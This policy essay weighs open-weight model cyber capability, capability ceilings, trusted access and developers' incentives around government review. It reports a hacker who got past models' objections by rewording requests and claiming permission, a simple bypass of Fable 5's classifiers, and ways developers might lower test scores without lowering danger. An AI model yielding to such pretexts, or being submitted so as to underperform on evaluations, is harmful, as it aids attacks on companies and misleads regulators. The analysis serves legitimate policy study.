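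Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested. The center put it about four months behind the US frontier. In Anthropic's results, reported in the same article, GLM-5.3 completed exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%.

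A gap of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance. On this test, anyone could download a model with roughly the exploit skill of Mythos Preview about twenty weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and declined to sell it.

Z.ai said GLM-5.3's cyber skill had grown faster than expected in the later stages of training. Anthropic gave a similar account of Mythos Preview. If both are right, an open-weight developer can release a model that is good at cyberattacks without intending to build one.

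Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4 came out about two months or more after GLM-5.3. Their ceilings prevent attacks only to the extent that the full versions would have been better at attacks than GLM-5.3, or much cheaper to run. Ding and Anderson don't show that this is the case, though it may be.

Cheaper models have improved too. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by XBOW, which sells automated security testing. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 without access to a program's source code also beat an earlier version that had access, so keeping source code private is a weaker defence than it used to be.

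XBOW counts Z.ai's older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 among a middle class of models that are now good enough to be worth running repeatedly. Albert Ziegler, its head of AI, says cheap models given more time can outperform larger ones. If every run were independent, three runs of a model that misses 40% of flaws would leave 6.4% undiscovered, fewer than a single run of a model that misses 10%. The real gain is smaller because a model tends to overlook the same flaws each time. Ziegler says the approach failed entirely half a year earlier, when cheap models could not stay on track during long tasks.

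XBOW sells a product built on AI, so it has an interest in saying that affordable models are good at hacking. Its results also come mostly from web applications, which are usually easier targets than a browser's defences. But many criminals attack web applications, so XBOW's tests may be more informative about ordinary crime than ExploitBench.

### The value of a few months' delay

Cyber skill was growing so fast in 2026 that even a four-month lag left a wide gap. Within days of GLM-5.3's weights being published, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, which completed 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs, more than four times as many as GLM-5.3, although Anthropic may have used somewhat different settings for the two.

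The difference affects how much an attacker has to spend. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 2 of 410 runs. If all flaws were equally hard, an attacker using it would need about 140 tries for an even chance of one complete exploit, compared with five or six using GLM-5.3 and one using Mythos 5.1. A ceiling that kept open models near the level of Opus 4.8 would have made complete exploits of this kind far more expensive. GLM-5.3 removed most of that protection in August.

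Running the weights also costs money. According to ChinaTalk, Z.ai's largest models have around a trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would fill about 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory, far more than an ordinary desktop computer has. Attackers can rent bigger machines or break into them, but not everyone yet has a model as strong as Claude Mythos 5 on their desk, which is the situation Uren tells governments to prepare for.

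If defenders get a better model months before attackers do, they have a chance to fix many of the vulnerabilities that attackers would have used. Johnson reports that Anthropic had teams of AI agents search 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared what they learned found 266 using 27 million.

The chance helps only if people install the fixes. The thousands of flaws that Project Glasswing's partners had found by June remain on every machine without the updates, and attackers can use the same methods to find them once an open model is good enough.

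Defenders also have resources that most tests leave out. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several specialists, including Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who wants businesses and software maintainers to concentrate on hardening their systems. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a forecast that AI agents could soon take over the whole internet, partly because it ignored law enforcement. Both were responding to fears about AI acting by itself, but their point applies at least as well to human criminals, who have to get away with the money.

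The delay is most useful when it applies to the first open model at a new level of skill. According to the US testers' ranking, that model was GLM-5.3. Instead of setting a ceiling, Z.ai privately warned organisations and waited two weeks after release before opening the weights. This let the company's reviewers find some flaws, but it left very little time for the rest of the world to install patches.

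Later ceilings could still limit misuse if they hold back the next jump in capability. If every leading open-weight developer kept to a ceiling, attackers would stay near the level of GLM-5.3 while approved defenders moved on to stronger models. A single developer's refusal would end this arrangement, and China alone has at least half a dozen companies building models of this size. A common rule would therefore be more effective than voluntary restraint by individual companies. China's draft might become such a rule, though its leniency towards open-source releases makes that less likely.

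### The skill that attackers have used

In the best-documented case in Uren's article, a single hacker without much skill used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, neither of which is open-weight, to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS Research, a malware analysis group, obtained his working files. He had carelessly edited his résumé, which gave his full name and location, on a hacked server he was using to launch attacks.

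He often gave the models only vague instructions. They looked up which services a company had exposed to the internet, suggested vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code, checked that it worked and collected the data. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models raised ten objections, nine from Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted that he had permission to test the target.

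Both models date from late 2025. Their successor, Claude Opus 4.6, could almost never complete a Firefox exploit, so the hacker was probably not relying on anything like the skill that worried Anthropic in Mythos Preview. A ceiling set just below Mythos Preview would not have protected those 14 companies. A ceiling low enough to protect them would have had to restrict finding exposed services and writing fairly simple exploits, which system administrators and security testers also do routinely.

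Uren thinks the hacker could now get the same automation from Qwen 3.6, an open model that people can run on their own machines. He offers no test of this, but it is plausible because even older open models have done well. An outside evaluation of Kimi 2.5, released in January, found it competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

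CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson relay this in a single sentence, without saying which version the hackers used, whether they ran it themselves, or what it did for them. The number of countries shows how widely the targets were spread, but not how much damage the hackers did or whether they would have failed with a weaker model.

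The two reports suggest that attackers use what is convenient and good enough. That agrees with the estimate by Anterola and colleagues that most of the harm from openly selling a model like Mythos Preview would come from common crimes. A ceiling on advanced exploit development does not affect most of those crimes.

But known cases are a poor sample of all misuse. The hacker in the OALABS report left his files where others could find them, and a careful group with a stronger model would be much harder to catch. A spy agency that used an open model to build a new browser exploit would keep it secret. The recorded attacks are good evidence that mid-level skill is enough for a lot of crime, but weak evidence that nobody is using more. The attacks that a ceiling is best suited to prevent are also rarer than these and potentially far worse.

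Uren concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle, and that governments should put their effort into better security instead. GLM-5.3 caught up quickly, which supports the view that the skill can't be kept from bad actors for good. But a delay can still help, because better security takes time to put in place. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly called on organisations to get ready, and a few extra months would help those that do.

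### Defenders who depend on open models

A capability ceiling built into open weights also takes the skill away from defenders. OpenAI or Anthropic can lift a block on a closed model for a security team whose identity it has checked, but lifting a block can't provide a skill that the weights themselves lack.

The ceiling may slow casual attackers and restrain ordinary defenders while barely hindering the most determined criminals. A criminal group that badly wants a skill the model lacks can pay for further training or wait for someone to share a retrained copy, but the person who looks after a small hospital's computers is unlikely to do either.

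Open models particularly suit some defenders. These defenders can examine confidential code without sending it to another company, they need no vetting, and no government can switch off a downloaded copy. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June gave security teams outside the United States good reason to value that last advantage. Uren points to the researchers Niels Provos and Karsten Nohl, who have written or spoken about using open-weight models to find bugs even though stronger closed models exist.

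Supporters of ceilings answer that trusted access can serve defenders better than open models can. Closed models are more capable, and specialised versions such as GPT-5.6-Cyber rarely refuse approved users. A bank or large software company that can get such a model loses little by not having a weaker open one.

The answer is less convincing for everyone else, because small organisations may fail the vetting. Volunteers who maintain open-source software, and security teams in countries that have poor relations with the US government, are likely to be among the last to get access.

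A developer could also publish the weights of a less capable version and keep a more capable one on its own servers for vetted users. China's draft would allow this for foreign customers because it doesn't treat API use as an export. Alibaba could already do this because it hasn't released the newest Qwen's full weights. Defenders who want an open model because they can't share their code still couldn't use the more capable version.

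How much defenders lose depends on which capabilities the developer removes. Ding and Anderson say the new Chinese models are supposed to combine weaker offence with better defence. Results from Anthropic's spring models make that partly believable, since Opus 4.8 reproduced nearly as many known flaws as Mythos Preview but completed far fewer exploits. If a ceiling covered only exploit development, defenders could still find and repair most flaws, but they would have no working exploit to prove which ones are urgent.

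Moonshot's approach sounds broader, and a broad filter could weaken secure coding too. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that stripping out offensive material is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but that no current method can eliminate the risk. He was judging how well it stops attackers. Measuring the harm to defenders would require testing whether Kimi K3.1 Pro still detects a missing length check as reliably as Kimi K3 did.

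## When building below the line pays

Moonshot had to build its limit into Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the weights. A developer that keeps its weights private has more options: it can give a fully skilled model to a short list of approved organisations, sell one to everybody behind strict classifiers, or sell a less skilled model with lighter classifiers. Anthropic did all three between April and July 2026, so the results can be compared, though there were only one or two releases of each kind.

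### Three ways to release a strong coding model

| | Full skill, restricted access (Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5) | Full skill, heavy blocks (Claude Fable 5) | Lower skill, lighter blocks (Claude Opus 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to general release | None for these models | Launch day, after a wait of about four months for safeguards | Launch day |
| Customers reached | About 50 organisations at first, about 200 by June | Anyone | Anyone |
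| Interruptions | Few for approved users | Under 5% of sessions at launch, probably more for programmers after July | About 85% fewer cyber interventions than Fable 5, by Anthropic's forecast |
| Government action | Mythos 5 suspended, then restored to some US organisations after 14 days | Suspended for 18 days | None known |

Anthropic lost the most time by restricting access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that the company had Mythos-class models in February and did not offer them generally until June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his estimate that this sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was answering a critic with a list of nine safety decisions that he said had cost the company money, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. In April, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s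 Spud Next?* asked whether talk of danger was hiding a shortage of computing power. If Anthropic couldn't have served the model to everyone anyway, it gave up less than Amodei suggests.

A short customer list didn't protect Mythos 5 from the suspension in June either, though it helped the model come back sooner.

Fable 5 reached far more people, but its strict blocks created a risk of their own. Anthropic's head of product management had called the launch "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Researchers then got past the blocks with a method that thezvi's *AI #173* describes as little more than asking Fable 5 to fix some code. Weaker models that could find the same flaws stayed on the market. A small hole in Fable 5's filter alarmed officials more than the same answer from a weaker model because only the filter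 kept the public from using Mythos 5's skill.

Opus 5 may lower that risk. An attacker who gets past its classifiers gains less. Anthropic also lets every customer search source code for flaws, so the request that caused the trouble in June would no longer count as a bypass. Still, Opus 5 is a single case, and it came out after Anthropic spent weeks working with the government.

### A break-even rule

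Suppose a model earns the same amount every day and sells for T days before its successor replaces it. If the government holds up the full-skill version, the developer loses D days of sales. The probability of a hold is p, so on average the developer loses pD days out of T.

A capability ceiling avoids the hold but loses some revenue, because some customers choose a more capable model. The ceiling pays when the share of revenue lost is smaller than pD/T.

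The Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days, and Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 after 60 days. If a model sold for 60 days has a 50% chance (an invented figure) of an 18-day suspension, the expected loss is nine days of sales, or 15%. A capability ceiling that drives away 10% of revenue would then pay, but one that drives away 20% would not. If the suspension instead lasted 13 days, as long as GPT-5.6 Sol spent in limited preview, the ceiling would break even at about 11% of revenue.

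| Case | p | D | T | Break-even share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspension | 0.5 | 18 | 60 | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | 0.5 | 13 | 60 | 11% |
| Full 30-day government review | 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| Fable 5 suspension, hold unlikely | 0.1 | 18 | 60 | 3% |
| Fable 5 suspension, model sells for longer | 0.5 | 18 | 120 | 7.5% |

The 30 days come from the executive order, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes them as a maximum. A developer could also use part of that time to finish its own launch work, so the actual delay might be well under 30 days.

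The probability of a hold matters most and is the hardest number to estimate. A company planning a launch in early July had just seen the government hold up Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it might have thought 50% was low. By November Anthropic had released several stronger models, apparently without a second suspension. If the chance of a hold had fallen to 10%, a ceiling would pay only if it cost less than 3% of revenue. That calculation would fit Anthropic's decision to sell Opus 5.5 with much more cyber skill than Opus 5, though there is no evidence that the company reasoned this way.

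Nobody knows in advance how long a hold will last, either. A week into the suspension, thezvi put the chance that it would end by 1 July at slightly under 50%. It ended on 30 June, but a developer has to plan for the average of the possible lengths. If 18 days and 42 days were equally likely, the average would be 30 days and the break-even share would rise to 25%.

A ceiling may also reduce the chance of a hold without removing it. If the ceiling cut that chance from 50% to 10%, the developer would save about seven days on average instead of nine, and the break-even share would be about 12%.

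Nobody outside the companies knows how much revenue a ceiling on cyber skill costs them. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $180 million a day from all its products, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He calls the quarter's 45% growth disappointing by the company's standards and blames people's dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Fable's data-retention terms, and strong competition from GPT-6 Astra. Those three Opus models are the ones whose cyber skill Anthropic tried to reduce or avoided training, but he doesn't connect their unpopularity to that. Opus 5's excellent programming scores suggest that most customers had little reason to miss the cyber training.

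### What the rule leaves out

Some lost sales come back. During the June suspension, Anthropic's customers could switch to Opus 4.8, and people who wait for a postponed launch may buy afterwards. If a third of the lost revenue returned in these ways, the 15% would fall to 10%.

The rule also assumes that the full-skill model has no other disadvantages, but Fable 5 had heavy blocks. If such blocks drive away 5% of revenue, a developer that could avoid both the blocks and the risk of a hold could afford to lose about 19% of revenue to the ceiling.

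Damage to a company's reputation can last longer than the hold. In the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the government might restrict its models again and that this could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Prospectuses list nearly everything that could go wrong, so the warning doesn't show how large the damage was. But unlike a delayed launch, a suspension interrupts work that customers have already built on a model.

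A developer might also have to pay for harm that its model helps to cause. Amodei argued in a November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care. Under that principle, a developer could be liable even if its model had passed a government review. A less skilled model is less likely to help cause harm, though a court might still ask why the developer hadn't blocked an obvious attack.

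Competitors can make building below the line more or less worthwhile. A hold costs more if a competitor launches during it and keeps the customers, while a ceiling costs more if a competitor sells the missing skill.

The largest omission from the developer's calculation is harm to everyone else. Anterola and colleagues estimated that openly selling a model at Mythos Preview's level would add about $68 billion a year in harm, or about $11 billion over 60 days. Even if all of Anthropic's revenue depended on one model, 15% of that revenue over the same period would be about $1.6 billion. The harm estimate assumes no access controls and could be several times too high, but the developer's calculation still leaves out most of what is at stake. A ceiling can therefore be worth having even if it is unprofitable for the developer. It can also be profitable while doing more damage to defenders than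 to attackers.

### What developers do when they know the line

A developer that knows where a threshold is can aim just below it. Companies in other regulated industries have done this, though their cases are only analogies for AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips above published performance limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower links to other chips, which kept it under one of the limits. A year later the government rewrote the rule to cover the A800.

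AI developers have much less control over a model's cyber skill than a chip maker has over the speed of a link, which it can set exactly. Opus 5 gained a lot of cyber skill even though Anthropic hadn't trained it for that. A developer aiming just below the line might exceed it, or might leave a wide margin and lose useful skill. Opus 5 scored close behind Mythos 5 on many tests, but we can't conclude from one model that developers are clustering below the line, especially when the government keeps its threshold secret.

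Lowering a model's test score may be easier than lowering its cyber skill. A company could submit the model with poor supporting software or a small token budget, or train away only its skill at the kind of exploit the test measures. The best-known analogy is Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. No AI developer is known to have done anything similar with a cyber test.

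Written assessments leave more room for gaming. In his commentary on Amodei's November essay, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's law and another for its own policy. A company with two documents can put less effort into the one that regulators read, though having two isn't evidence of deception.

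Developers can also divide skill between products. In the 1990s, US export rules limited the length of encryption keys, the secret numbers that protect a message, so Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption at home and a weaker version abroad. Some websites still supported the weak keys long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could exploit this. OpenAI and Anthropic now also sell separate general and security products. This hasn't let OpenAI avoid its own thresholds, since it rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High and GPT-6 Cyber Critical. But developers who apply a threshold to each model separately can miss what an attacker could do by combining models, for instance by finding a flaw with Opus 5 and building the exploit with an open-weight model.

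A threshold may also discourage work on defence. A company that leaves all cyber tasks out of training to keep its model's scores down also leaves out practice at repairing systems. But the largest companies did not cut back on defensive tools in 2026. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A small developer has less to gain from a strong cyber model because it may not be able to afford the staff to vet users. If thresholds do reduce defensive work, they would probably do so first at small developers.

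Despite complaints about clustering, models that stop just below the threshold can be a sign that it is working, just as a speed limit of 70 is working if most drivers go at 68. A regulator that sets the threshold where serious danger begins should be pleased to see models stay just under it.

Whether a threshold prevents harm depends on where it is set and whether the test measures the danger. If a developer lowers a model's test score without making the model less dangerous, the threshold prevents nothing. Cyber harm also grows gradually with a model's skill, and common crimes don't require the most advanced exploits. Ten models just below the threshold could therefore lead to more of those crimes than one model above it with good safeguards.

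Amodei's proposal would give developers a reason to improve safety as well as to stay below a capability threshold. He wants the law to stop companies from training or releasing models above certain thresholds unless their safety and security improve to match. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting computing power for AI research because it rewards companies for building safer technology. The executive order's benchmark, by contrast, does not take safeguards into account.

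### Secret lines and moving lines

When a line is secret, developers can't tell how much cyber skill a model must give up to stay below it. A cautious company may give up too much, including skill that defenders could use, while a bolder company may go over the line by mistake and lose weeks of sales.

Companies that officials have briefed can make better guesses about p and D. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House framework published, and that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. Even briefed companies couldn't estimate p or D with any confidence, because, as Axios reported in August, they still didn't know how long a review would take or who would examine their models.

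Publishing the line would help developers plan, but it would also let them cluster more precisely just below it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise based on export controls, under which the government has for decades published limits on encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, officials would publish the kinds of cyber skill or the amount of computing power that trigger a review, and keep the detailed tests secret. Developers could then tell whether to expect a review but couldn't train a model on the test questions.

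Nvidia designed the A800 to fall just below the limits on chip exports. AI developers could likewise build models to stay just under a public screen's threshold, so the screen would need regular updates. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for openness. A Semafor columnist who otherwise defended the government's secrecy acknowledged that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods.

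A developer gives up little by staying below a line that rises with the frontier. Its model only has to be weaker than the best one available, and after a couple of months it can release the skill it held back. Such a line also gives companies a reason to delay releases. A company with a model slightly stronger than everything on sale could hold it until a rival launched something better, then release it unchanged as the second-best model. If two companies both did this, each would wait for the other, but probably not for long, because the first to release would gain sales.

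If the line is fixed, waiting doesn't help, and a model kept below it falls further behind unrestricted competitors every month. Companies may abandon a fixed line for that reason. Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to stop training a model that reached a certain level unless it could be confident of safety. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A fixed line is more likely to last if the law applies it to every developer.

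### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei described another choice: keep a strong model's skill and wait until the safeguards were better. His essay covered two delays, which Johnson's report combined. The six-week delay applies to pretraining of Anthropic's next model, which the company moved from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Johnson quotes Amodei's reason for the pause, which was that the company's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Amodei gave no end date for it.

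The release pause is the closer alternative to a capability ceiling. The training delay has broader aims, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Mathur reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

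He called six weeks substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap with China may be smaller in cybersecurity, where US government testers put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 about four months behind. Six weeks is more than a third of that. Researchers at METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, had also just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks would mean losing as much progress as Anthropic previously made in twelve.

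Outsiders can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. In October, Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The piece accepts that the schedule changed in some way, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept launching products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

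Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI. The rise is poor evidence that a delay is good for business, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

If a model has 60 days before a successor replaces it, a 42-day delay that is certain to happen costs 70% of its revenue, far more than the 15% loss that would justify a ceiling under the break-even rule. The loss is smaller if the successor is also delayed and the older models continue to sell in the meantime.

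Better safeguards can also serve several models, whereas a developer loses revenue to a ceiling with each release. A ceiling that cuts revenue by 15% for 60 days costs the equivalent of nine days of sales. Over five models, that adds up to 45 days, slightly more than a single six-week postponement. If the improved safeguards work for all five models, postponing costs no more than the ceilings would have, and customers and approved defenders get the models' full skill.

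Classifiers may not stay adequate for long. Anthropic spent the spring building classifiers strong enough for Fable 5 and added a stricter one in June. By November it had decided that its classifiers weren't good enough for its newest models.
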